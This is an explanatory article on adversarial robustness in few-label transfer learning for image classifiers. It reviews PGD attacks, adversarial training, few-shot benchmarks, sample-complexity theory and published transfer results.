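# Adversarial Robustness in Transfer Learning with Few Labelled Examples

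## What does it mean to transfer robustness to a task with few labels?

Transfer learning means training a neural network on one large dataset and then adapting it to a different task, mostly because the new task has too few labelled examples to train a network from scratch. It is standard practice in image classification. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, already turns pictures into useful numerical descriptions, and a few labelled pictures may be enough to match those descriptions to new classes. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to stay correct when someone deliberately alters its inputs. A network can carry its accuracy over to a new task without being robust there, and the usual way of adding robustness needs more labelled data than the new task has.

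### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make a model assign an image to a chosen wrong class. They found such a change for every image they tried, and it was usually too faint for a person to notice. Random noise does far less damage. When they added enough noise to make handwritten digits hard to read, the classifier still got about half of them right, while adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to 0%.

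*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced this to simple arithmetic. Suppose a model adds up its *n* input values, each multiplied by a weight of average size *m*. An attacker who shifts every value by a tiny amount ε, each in the direction that makes the model's error worse, moves the total by ε × *m* × *n*. A colour image of only 84 by 84 pixels has 21,168 input values, so changes that are invisible individually can add up to a large change in the total.

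The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any single value (an ℓ∞ limit). Most digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers write the budget as a fraction of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight levels, about 3% of the full range. Some papers write this as ε = 8.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats one update:

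$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after *t* steps, *y* is its true label and θ is the network's weights. The loss *L* grows as the prediction for the true label gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each input value to raise the loss; sgn keeps this direction and discards the size, and α sets the step length. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains all the changes that the budget allows, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, a value can move from its original level to the edge in four steps, so PGD-20 uses most of its 20 steps to find which direction each value should move.

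Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single objective. For a finite training set *D* it takes this form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

For one image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the inner maximum is the loss under the most harmful change $\delta_i$ that moves no input value by more than ε. The sum, divided by the number of images |*D*|, averages this worst-case loss over the training set, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights θ to make the average small. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice PGD approximates it. Adversarial training alternates between attacking each training image using the current weights and updating the weights on the attacked images. The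 attacks are recomputed after each update because the old adversarial examples were made for the previous weights.

Mądry and colleagues used this loop to train a network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The network reached 87.3% clean accuracy (accuracy on unmodified images) and 45.8% robust accuracy under PGD-20 at ε = 8/255. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy when trained only on unmodified images, so training for robustness lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Even with 5,000 training images per class, the robust network misclassified more than half of the attacked images. A robust accuracy figure holds only for the stated attack and budget, since a stronger attack can only lower it.

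### One backbone and twenty-five labels

For example, a person might want to tell five species of beetle apart using five labelled photographs of each, 25 in all. She starts from a common image network, ResNet-50, that someone else trained on ImageNet. ImageNet is the source and the beetle photographs are the target. The network's backbone turns a photograph into 2,048 numbers, called features, and its head turns those features into a label. The old head can only assign the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which don't include her species, so she replaces it with a new one for five classes.

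She now has to decide how much of the network to change. Linear probing freezes the backbone and trains only the new head. If $z(x,\theta^*)$ denotes the features of image *x* under the frozen weights $\theta^*$, and *w* the weights of the head, linear probing minimises the loss over *w* alone. That is 2,048 × 5 = 10,240 weights, already a lot for 25 photographs. Full fine-tuning minimises the same loss over both *w* and θ, which means more than 20 million weights. Adversarial fine-tuning also updates the network, but it trains on attacked versions of the 25 photographs, which puts the inner maximum back into the objective. Zhao (2025) reports in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* that this can take up to ten times as long as standard fine-tuning.

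A model fine-tuned on few labels can overfit even without an attacker. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) fine-tuned an ordinary pre-trained classifier on only the few labelled images of a new five-class task and reported "massive overfitting". Clean accuracy fell from 36.6% to 36.2% with one image per class, but rose from 46.0% to 52.2% with five. Adversarial fine-tuning can also cause robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while falling on test images.

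Robust transfer aims to do most of the work of making a model robust during pre-training. A robust backbone is one whose pre-training included adversarial training. *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) proposed fitting a new head to such a backbone on ordinary target images, so that the model inherits robustness without any attacks on target images during training. If this works for the beetles, the model only has to learn the species from the 25 labels; otherwise, it has to learn robustness from them too.

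The attacker here alters photographs that arrive after the model is finished. In *Defensive Few-shot Adversarial Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) explicitly assume that the attacker can change the test images but has no access to the labelled ones. A different attacker could tamper with the 25 labelled photographs, which is known as poisoning. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) describes a poisoning attack that cuts accuracy sharply even when only a small part of the labelled set is corrupt. A defence against altered test images does not automatically protect against poisoning.

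### What papers mean by limited data

The beetle problem is an *N*-way *K*-shot task, with *N* = 5 and *K* = 5. Vinyals and colleagues define this as a task in which the model receives *K* labelled examples from each of *N* classes that its pre-training did not include, and must sort a separate batch of images into those classes. The labelled examples form the support set and the test images form the query set. Random guessing is right 1/*N* of the time on average. Results from a single task this small are noisy, so researchers average over many tasks. Li and colleagues tested on 3,000 five-way five-shot tasks.

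Other papers keep every class of an existing dataset and cut the number of labelled images per class, typically to between 1 and 16. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026), which adapts models that link images with text, does this for eleven datasets at 1, 4 and 16 images per class. It also tunes a model on ImageNet with 16 images for each of the 1,000 classes. This "16-shot" setting uses a small share of ImageNet but still requires 16,000 labels, 640 times as many as the beetle collection. Choosing among 1,000 classes is also harder than choosing among five. Random guessing is right 0.1% of the time with 1,000 classes and 20% with five, so an accuracy of 40% would be impressive on ImageNet but poor on a five-class task.

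"Limited data" can also mean a small but ordinary dataset with tens or hundreds of images per class. Shafahi and colleagues studied what they call the low-data regime by training on subsets of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each, and varying the number of images per class. At 50 images per class, the training set would have 5,000 labels. That is enough for methods that cannot work with 25 labels, so success there does not show that a method would work in the five-shot case. Much of the research on robust transfer uses all 50,000 labelled training images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as its target, which is not limited data in any of these senses.

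Even the strictest few-shot benchmarks provide plenty of labels for some classes. The most common one is Mini-ImageNet, which Vinyals and colleagues assembled from ImageNet. It has 100 classes with 600 colour images each, at 84 by 84 pixels. They trained on 80 classes and tested on 20. Li and colleagues use 64 base classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 novel classes for testing. Only the novel classes are short of labels. The base classes supply 64 × 600 = 38,400 labelled images, which a developer may freely attack, train on and design defences around.

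The novel classes in Mini-ImageNet come from ImageNet, so a backbone trained on all of ImageNet has already learned from labelled images of them. Its Mini-ImageNet score therefore overstates how well it handles classes that are new to it. For this reason, Vinyals and colleagues excluded the test classes when they trained their baseline classifier.

### Defences that act on features

Adversarial training changes a network's weights without specifying how its features should respond to an attack. A feature-level defence acts on the features directly. It may keep them close to those of a robust model, clean them after an attack has distorted them, align the features of an attacked image with those of the original, or augment them with artificial variants. For example, *Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations* (Dong, Wang and colleagues,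 2022) passes the features of attacked images through a "feature purifier".

When labels are scarce, the choice of training data for such a defence matters a good deal. One option is to use data from the target task. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) does this for a system that spots defective items, training a purifier on the support images while the backbone stays frozen. The purifier learns to map the features of a perturbed support image back to those of the clean one, and a second loss term penalises changes to features that were already clean. A purifier trained this way for the beetles would learn from the right kind of image, but from only 25 of them.

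Li and colleagues instead train for robustness on the source data. They sample small tasks from the 64 base classes, attack the query images, and penalise the network when the features of the attacked images are distributed differently from those of the clean ones. They then apply the trained network to novel classes. This defence learns from tens of thousands of images, but none belong to the novel classes, so its value depends on whether attacks distort the features of novel classes in much the same way as those of base classes.

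### What happens without any defence

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein, 2019) tests three well-known few-shot learners against PGD-20 at ε = 8/255. All three are naturally trained, meaning pre-trained only on unmodified images, and keep the backbone frozen on a new task. They differ in the head. ProtoNet averages the support features of each class and assigns a query image to the class with the nearest average. R2-D2 fits a ridge regression to the support features, and MetaOptNet fits a support vector machine, a classifier that is fitted to leave a wide margin between classes. The table gives clean and then robust accuracy, in per cent, on Mini-ImageNet and on CIFAR-FS, a similar benchmark made from CIFAR-100.

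| Learner | Mini-ImageNet, 1 image per class | Mini-ImageNet, 5 images per class | CIFAR-FS, 1 image per class | CIFAR-FS, 5 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 43.26 / 0.00 | 70.23 / 0.00 | 59.56 / 0.00 | 79.66 / 0.00 |
| R2-D2 | 55.22 / 0.00 | 73.02 / 0.00 | 68.36 / 0.00 | 82.81 / 0.00 |
| MetaOptNet | 60.65 / 0.00 | 78.12 / 0.00 | 70.99 / 0.00 | 84.11 / 0.00 |

Each figure is computed from 150,000 test samples. Zero accuracy is worse than guessing, which is possible because the attack pushes every prediction away from the true label. Going from one labelled image per class to five raises clean accuracy by 13 to 27 points but does not improve accuracy under attack. MetaOptNet's wide margin does not help either, because a margin protects against small changes in the features, and in a naturally trained backbone a small change to the pixels can cause a large change in the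 features.

Naturally trained models fail just as completely when labels are abundant, so the shortage of labels does not explain the zeros. Shafahi and colleagues measured 95.01% clean accuracy and 0.00% under PGD-20 for a network trained on all 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. When they put a new head on a frozen, naturally trained ImageNet backbone, again with the full CIFAR-10 as target, they got 90.49% clean and 0.01% robust accuracy at a smaller budget of 5/255. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* states that scarce data makes few-shot learners more vulnerable, which may well be true, but the zeros cannot show it. Scarcity does take away the known remedy, adversarial training, which needs more labelled data than ordinary training does.

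Goldblum and colleagues tested adversarial fine-tuning on a naturally trained MAML, a learner that updates all its weights on each new task. They fine-tuned it on attacked support images from Mini-ImageNet. With five images per class, robust accuracy rose from 0.03% to 1.55%, while clean accuracy fell from 60.25% to 32.45%. With one image per class, robust accuracy reached 0.20%. The adaptation ran for only ten steps on each task, so a longer or better-tuned procedure might do more. Robust accuracy was much higher on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. There, the naturally trained MAML kept 82.28% robust accuracy with five images per class and no defence, and adversarial fine-tuning raised that to 87.94%.

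## Why does robustness need more labels than accuracy?

Adversarial fine-tuning on five images per class barely made MAML robust, and the short training may not be the only reason. A labelled set can be large enough for a model to learn to classify ordinary inputs but too small for it to learn to classify attacked ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for artificial data simple enough to analyse exactly.

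### The Gaussian model

Each input *x* is a list of *d* numbers, and its label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Inputs of class +1 scatter around an unknown centre θ, and inputs of class −1 scatter around −θ:

$$x = y\theta + \sigma z$$

Here *z* is noise, drawn independently for each coordinate from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets its strength. The learner gets *n* labelled examples. The simplest way to use them is to multiply each example by its label, so that they all scatter around θ, and take the average, $w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$. A new input *x* gets the label +1 if ⟨*w*, *x*⟩ (the sum of the products of matching entries) is positive, and −1 otherwise.

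Schmidt and colleagues assume that θ has length √*d*, which makes a typical entry about 1 in size, and that σ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. Under these conditions, a classifier trained on one labelled example has, with high probability, a clean error of at most 1%. The noise in any single coordinate may be several times stronger than the signal, but the classifier adds up the weak signals from all *d* coordinates, and the noise mostly cancels.

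Now let an attacker move every coordinate by up to ε. For budgets between $\frac14 d^{-1/4}$ and ¼, averaging still achieves a robust error of at most 1%, provided that *n* is at least a constant times ε²√*d*. The main theorem is a limit on all learning methods, including neural networks. It takes σ equal to a constant times $d^{1/4}$ and draws the entries of θ from a standard normal distribution. If

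$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

then the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/*d*)/2, which is practically a coin flip.

In this model, clean accuracy needs one label however large *d* is, while robust accuracy needs a number that grows roughly as √*d*. Going from a 32 by 32 colour image to a 224 by 224 one multiplies *d* by 49, which would require about seven times as many labels at a fixed perturbation budget. Real photographs don't follow the model, because their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The theorem also leaves its constants unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate how many beetle photographs to label.

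### A worked example

Take *d* = 10,000, entries of θ equal to +1 or −1, σ = 10 and ε = 0.5. By the arithmetic that Goodfellow and colleagues described, the worst attack lowers the score of the correct class by ε‖*w*‖₁, where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Before the attack the score has mean ⟨*w*, θ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖*w*‖₂, where ‖*w*‖₂ is the ordinary length of *w*. The error is therefore

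$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\langle w,\theta\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where Φ(*a*) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below *a*. Setting ε = 0 gives the clean error. The mean score ⟨*w*, θ⟩ is about 10,000 whatever the number of labels.

| Labels (*n*) | Noise in the score, σ‖*w*‖₂ | Loss to the attack, ε‖*w*‖₁ | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
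| 1 | 10,050 | 40,100 | 16% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 3,320 | 13,200 | 0.13% | 84% |
| 100 | 1,410 | 5,800 | near 0 | 0.16% |

With ten labels, the classifier is almost perfect on clean inputs but wrong on five out of six attacked ones. One label gives a clean error of 16%, but reaching the same robust error takes 34 labels. A robust classifier exists, and the learner only needs more labels to find it. With unlimited labels, *w* would equal θ, the attack would lower the score by only 5,000, and the robust error would be about three in ten million.

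Robustness needs more labels because estimation errors in *w* harm it more than they harm accuracy. Each entry of *w* is the true ±1 plus an error with standard deviation σ/√*n*. On a clean input, errors in different coordinates change the score in different directions and largely cancel. An attacker shifts each input coordinate against the sign of its entry in *w*, so the effects all add up, and an entry that is pure error helps the attacker as much as a correct one. After one label, the entries of *w* have an average size of 8, although the true entries have size 1.

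For a linear classifier, the worst attack is known exactly, so adversarial training amounts to adding ε‖*w*‖₁ to the ordinary loss. If the loss is minus the score and the length of *w* has a fixed limit, the solution is to shrink every entry of the average towards zero by ε and set any entry smaller than ε to zero. With the same ten examples, this lowers the robust error from 84% to about 77%. Shrinking by 4, which corresponds to training against eight times the ε used in the test, lowers it to about 38% and raises the clean error to 1.8%. Strong regularisation (any pressure towards simpler or smaller weights) therefore lowers the robust error more here than training against an attack of the size used in the test, but neither comes close to the result with 100 labels.

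### How far the limit reaches

The worked example shows the mechanism but isn't an instance of the theorems. Its budget is above ¼, its θ has entries of ±1 and its clean error after one label is 16% instead of 1%. Schmidt and colleagues also give a version of the limit that holds for any σ and ε, again with the entries of θ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The expected robust error of any method is at least

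$$\frac12\,\Pr\left[\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\;\max_i |v_i|\le\varepsilon\right]$$

where *v* is a list of *d* standard normal draws. The square root is the typical size of an entry in the best possible guess at θ after *n* examples. With σ = 10 and one example it is about 0.1, and the largest of 10,000 entries is about 0.4. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can therefore subtract the whole guess from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. To anyone who has seen only that one example, the two classes now look identical, and no architecture or amount of computing can separate them.

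With the example's numbers, the formula gives a minimum robust error of 49.7% for one label and 1.4% for two. At this size, the theorem rules out little beyond robustness from a single label, so the 84% robust error at ten labels reflects a poor learning method as well as a shortage of data.

The gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every input value is +1 or −1, and rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any attack with a budget below 1. One label is then enough for both clean and robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues found that a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly pure black and white. On CIFAR-10 it made no significant difference. Omniglot's characters are also dark strokes on a plain background, which may be why even an undefended MAML stayed largely robust there.

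Their experiments with natural images agree qualitatively with the theory. They trained networks on class-balanced subsets of several datasets. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, adversarial training fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. These experiments were not few-shot, but they show that the failure was in generalisation, because the network could represent a robust solution for the images it had seen.

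For some data, the number of extra samples needed for robustness doesn't grow with dimension. *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (Mousavi-Hosseini, 2024) shows this for problems in which the label depends on only a few directions in the input, and those directions are statistically independent of the rest. A learner can then find ordinary features first and tune a linear head robustly afterward. Most photographs probably fall somewhere between this case and the Gaussian model, where the signal is spread thinly over every coordinate.

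### How a shared representation moves the cost

Transfer learning can get round the limit by using what the learner found in earlier tasks. Suppose those tasks have revealed 100 directions, and that θ is some combination of them. The learner can remove the part of its average that lies outside those directions. This keeps all of the signal and, if the directions spread evenly over the coordinates, only a hundredth of the noise variance. With those directions, one labelled example is as useful as 100 without them, and the robust error after a single example falls from 99.9% to 0.16%.

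Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, made this division of costs precise for clean accuracy. There are *t* source tasks with *n* labels each and a target task with *m* labels. All tasks share one feature map *h* from a class of possible maps $\mathcal{H}$, and each has its own head from a simpler class $\mathcal{F}$. The learner fits *h* on the source tasks, freezes it, and fits only a new head on the target. Up to logarithmic factors, its excess risk (how much worse its expected loss is than that of the best predictor) is at most

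$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H})+t\,C(\mathcal{F})}{nt}}+\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{m}}$$

*C* measures how complex a class is, and ν measures task diversity, which is how well the source tasks together exercise all the features the target might need. The complexity of the feature map appears only in the source term, so with plentiful source data, the target labels are needed only to learn the head. For the beetle classifier, that means learning the head's 10,240 weights instead of the whole network's.

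Even so, if *C* counts weights, the target term for the 25 beetle labels is √(10,240/25), or about 20, which is too large for a useful guarantee. If *C* instead measures the size of the weights, the term may be much smaller for a head with small weights.

The bound also has conditions that real transfer problems rarely meet. The inputs of all tasks must come from the same distribution, but ImageNet photographs and close-ups of beetles, for example, do not. The true feature map and heads must also belong to the classes that the learner searches, and the source tasks must be diverse in the sense of ν.

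Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning*, proved a counterpart for robust risk. With *d* input values and *k* features, and leaving out the factor for diversity, the excess robust risk is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,C(\mathcal{F})}{n}+\frac{d\,C(\mathcal{H})}{nt}}+\sqrt{\frac{k\,C(\mathcal{F})}{m}}$$

The attack multiplies the source terms of the clean bound by about √*d* and the target term by about √*k*. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, *d* is 150,528 input values, whereas for ResNet-50, *k* is 2,048 features. The target term therefore increases by the smaller factor. That increase is still large, but the bound is an upper limit, and the true increase may be far smaller. For smooth losses, if the function classes contain a predictor with no robust error, the excess risk shrinks in proportion to 1/*m* instead of 1/√*m*.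 Halving it then takes twice as many labels instead of four times as many.

Watkins and colleagues get this result by making stronger assumptions. Both stages must use adversarial training, so the learner also attacks the few target images when it fits the head. The tasks must also have robust diversity, meaning any feature map that is nearly the best for robustness on the source tasks must be nearly the best for robustness on the target. Nobody can check this directly for a real pair of datasets, and it comes close to assuming that robustness transfers.

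A bound that covers a head fitted on clean target images comes from Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*. It limits the gap between robust and clean loss, so it can't guarantee that either is low. For a linear head with the usual cross-entropy loss, on any set of *N* images,

$$\text{robust loss}-\text{clean loss}\;\le\;2\,\max_j\|W_j\|_2\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2$$

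Here *g* is the backbone and $W_j$ holds the head's weights for class *j*. The average on the right is the adversarial sensitivity score, the furthest an attack can move the features of a typical image. The number of target labels isn't in the formula, so it can matter only through the head's learned weights. Computing the score doesn't require labels either, so someone with 25 labelled beetle images and a thousand unlabelled ones could measure it before training anything.

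The ceiling is loose. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 backbone transferred to CIFAR-10, it is 8.6, while the measured gap was 0.74. Penalizing the head's weights halved the largest $\|W_j\|_2$ and reduced the gap to 0.46. Nern and colleagues fitted these heads on ordinary datasets, not few-shot tasks, so a head fitted to very few images could have quite different weights.

### When source and target differ

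The sensitivity score shows one way in which transfer fails. Nern and colleagues measured it for a robust ImageNet backbone and got 1.27 on ImageNet itself and 2.75 on Intel Image, another collection of photographs. It was 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, which consists of 28 by 28 pictures of clothing. They had to enlarge these small images to fit the backbone. Adversarial training had made the features stable around images like those in the backbone's training data, but not around images that look very different. The bound still holds for such images, but it guarantees little.

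Transfer can also fail when the features miss some of the information needed for the target task. In the Gaussian example, suppose the 100 inherited directions capture only a quarter of θ's squared length. Even with unlimited target labels, the learner can recover only that part. Its clean error would be about three in ten million, because the signal is strong enough that a quarter of it suffices for clean accuracy, but its robust error could reach 50%. Testing on clean target images would not reveal this problem.

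*On the Hardness of Robustness Transfer* (Deng, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2023) analyses the harsher case in which a source model is applied directly to the target without a new head. Its upper bound on the target's robust risk is the source's robust risk plus several penalties. One penalty, the adversarial discrepancy, is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers, between how strongly the pair can disagree under attack on the source and on the target. Another measures the complexity of the model class under attack, which the paper proves is always greater than its clean counterpart for linear models. A larger upper bound doesn't prove that robustness will be lost in any given case, but it means that guaranteeing robust transfer takes more data or more similar datasets than guaranteeing clean transfer. The paper also shows that low robust risk on the source implies low clean risk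 on the target, up to an error that depends on ε.

### Does robust pre-training also save labels for clean accuracy?

That last result suggests that a robust backbone might be useful even when nobody will attack the model. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*. They pre-trained four ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, one naturally and three adversarially, and fine-tuned them on clean images from six target datasets. The target sets ranged from 100 to 25,600 images, with 20 random repeats for each of the smaller sizes. On CIFAR-100, 100 images means one per class, so the lower end of this range is few-shot.

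The best robust backbone had higher clean accuracy than the natural one on all six targets, and its lead was larger when there were fewer target images. It was pre-trained against attacks that limited the overall length of the change, $\|\delta\|_2\le 3$, rather than the change to each pixel. The benefit was greatest for SVHN and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), the two targets least like ImageNet. With 3,200 images from CIFAR-10, the lead was about five points. Utrera and colleagues did not attack the fine-tuned models, so their results do not show that those models inherited any robustness.

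They attribute the lead to the features that survive adversarial training. Natural networks rely heavily on texture, while robust ones rely more on shape, which is more likely to carry over to a new kind of picture. On a blurred version of Caltech101, with 30 images for each of 101 classes, the robust backbone reached 85.3% and the natural one 80.7%.

How well a robust backbone transfers depends on the type of attack used in pre-training. Backbones trained against per-pixel limits of 4/255 and 8/255 transferred less well than the one with the length limit. Shafahi and colleagues had found that a robust ImageNet backbone with a per-pixel limit of 5/255 was less accurate than a natural one on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Only some robust backbones transfer better than natural ones, so a developer would have to compare backbones on the task at hand.

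Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, offer a theory of the gain. They use a linear version of the shared-feature set-up, with *p* input values, *r* shared directions, *T* source tasks of at least *n* labels each and *m* target labels. Ordinary training gives an excess clean risk of at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{r+\log n}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{r^2p}{nT}}$$

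Without source tasks, it would be about √(*p*/*m*). Watkins and colleagues describe this work as a bound on adversarial loss, but it defines a risk that involves no attack on the target, and it fits the head to clean target data.

Adversarial training on the source improves the second term in two situations. First, some source tasks may have much stronger signals than others. An attack with a budget between the two strengths masks the weak signals, so the learner takes its features from the strong tasks. Second, only about *s* of the *p* input values may matter in each task. A per-coordinate attack adds the penalty ε‖*w*‖₁, as in the worked example, which removes the irrelevant values. The *p* in the bound then becomes *s*², apart from a logarithmic factor. If the data have neither structure, adversarial training does not help, because ordinary training is already close to the best possible.

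In this theory the gain does not depend on *m*, whereas Utrera and colleagues saw it grow as target images became scarcer. The difference probably comes from how much of the model each group froze. Deng, Zhang and colleagues keep all the features fixed, so adding target labels cannot correct flaws in them. Utrera and colleagues also updated the last three blocks of the network, which can correct poor features if there are enough target images.

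Both explanations leave open whether robustness itself does the work. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Models May Not Transfer Better*, argue that it does not. On their account, adversarial training helps because it regularises the model, and other regularisers can do the same without making it robust. Watkins and colleagues sum up the finding as robustness being neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. Xu and colleagues extend the argument to augmentation at the level of features, where training adds random variation to a network's features instead of its inputs. The simplest case takes one line. If a linear head *w* predicts *y* from features *z* with squared loss, and training adds independent noise η of variance τ² to each feature, then

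$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\langle w,z+\eta\rangle-y)^2\right]=(\langle w,z\rangle-y)^2+\tau^2\|w\|_2^2$$

The noise has the same effect as a penalty on large weights in the head. It does not affect how far an attacker can move the features by changing pixels, so a model can be regularised this way and remain as easy to attack as before.

The evidence from Utrera and colleagues partly fits this view. They pre-trained a backbone on images with random noise instead of attacks, and it transferred better than the naturally trained one but not as well as the adversarially trained ones. Attacks may regularise more strongly than noise of the same size, or robustness may help transfer in some other way. Separating these explanations would require comparing backbones that are equally regularised but differ in robustness, at both 100 and 25,600 target images.

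## Does robustness persist when only a new classifier is trained?

Linear probing trains a new classifier but leaves the backbone unchanged, so the resulting model might inherit the stability of the backbone's features. This depends on how far an attack can move an image's features and how close those features lie to the new classifier's decision boundaries.

### The margin argument

Let $g(x)$ be the features of image *x*, $w_j$ the head's weights for class *j*, and $b_j$ a constant that the head adds to that class's score. Suppose no attack within the budget can move the features of this image by more than a distance $r(x)$. Then an attack can shrink the gap between the scores of the true class *y* and another class *j* by at most $\|w_y-w_j\|_2\,r(x)$. The prediction is safe if, for every other class *j*,

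$$\frac{(w_y-w_j)^\top g(x)+b_y-b_j}{\|w_y-w_j\|_2}\;>\;r(x)$$

The left side is the margin, the distance from the features to the boundary between the two classes. A robust backbone keeps $r(x)$ small, so a head can be safe with a modest margin even if it was never trained on attacked images.

The margin depends on the head as well as the backbone, because the head places the boundaries using only the support images. In a simplified beetle problem with two species and two features, the first feature is 2 for species A and −2 for species B. The second depends only on the lighting and can be anywhere between −2 and 2 for both species. An attack can move the features by up to 1 in any direction. The best boundary ignores the lighting, so every photograph is a distance of 2 from it and safe from the attack.

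Suppose the only labelled photograph of A is bright, at (2, 2), and the only one of B is dark, at (−2, −2). The head with the widest margin puts its boundary halfway between them, where the two features sum to zero. A new photograph of A with lighting *s* lies (2 + *s*)/√2 from that boundary. The head classifies it correctly for any *s* above −2, but robustly only for *s* above about −0.59. If lighting varies evenly, clean accuracy is 100% and robust accuracy is about 65%, although another head on the same backbone could reach 100% on both.

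A new classifier can also rely on features that adversarial training on the source task didn't make stable. That training penalises changes in the scores of the source classes, and only indirectly limits how far the features move. ImageNet's 1,000 classes give at most 999 independent score differences, while ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. At least 1,049 independent directions in feature space therefore have no effect on the source predictions, and an attack may be able to move the features a long way in those directions. A beetle classifier that relied on those directions would get little protection from the source training.

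### Retraining a robust network block by block

Shafahi and colleagues looked for the layers that make a network robust. They divided adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 17 blocks each. They reset the block nearest the output to random weights, retrained it on clean images for 20,000 steps, and measured accuracy under PGD-20 at ε = 8/255. Then they did the same with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on until they had retrained the whole network.

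Retraining only the last blocks on clean images did not reduce robustness, and retraining only the final normalisation and linear layers raised it slightly. When more blocks were retrained, robust accuracy dropped suddenly. A head trained on clean images can therefore be robust if the features beneath it are. However, the experiment retrained each network on the dataset it was first trained on, with all 50,000 images and the same classes. The features had already been through adversarial training for those classes, so the experiment shows where in the network the robustness lies but does not test whether it transfers to a new task.

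### Frozen transfers to full-sized datasets

Shafahi and colleagues froze a robust backbone and trained only a linear head on clean images from the target task. The table compares this with adversarial training on the target task. All robust accuracies are measured under PGD-20. The "surviving share" is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, or roughly the share of correct predictions that an attack fails to overturn.

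| Source → target | Labelled target images | ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Surviving share | Robust accuracy, adversarial training on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 8/255 | 72.05% | 17.70% | 25% | 45.84% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 8/255 | 41.59% | 11.63% | 28% | 22.76% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5/255 | 88.33% | 22.66% | 26% | 53.11% |
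| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 5/255 | 68.88% | 15.21% | 22% | 29.54% |

Some robustness clearly transfers. With a naturally trained CIFAR-100 backbone, the CIFAR-10 classifier had 83.05% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy, so the 17.70% in the first row comes from the robust backbone. But transfers with a frozen backbone reach only two-fifths to half of the robust accuracy achieved by adversarial training on the target. Clean accuracy in the first row is also lower, at 72.05% compared with 87.25%.

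None of these results comes from a few-shot setting. A head trained on 50,000 labels is probably close to the best that clean training can produce on those features, while a head trained on the same features with 25 labels is worse.

Shafahi and colleagues say that the CIFAR-10 classifier keeps most of the robustness of its ImageNet source, which had about 27% robust accuracy on ImageNet. That comparison overstates how much robustness was kept, because the source had to choose among 1,000 classes and the new classifier among only ten. Under attack, the source kept about 46% of its 59.05% clean accuracy, while the new classifier kept 26% of its own.

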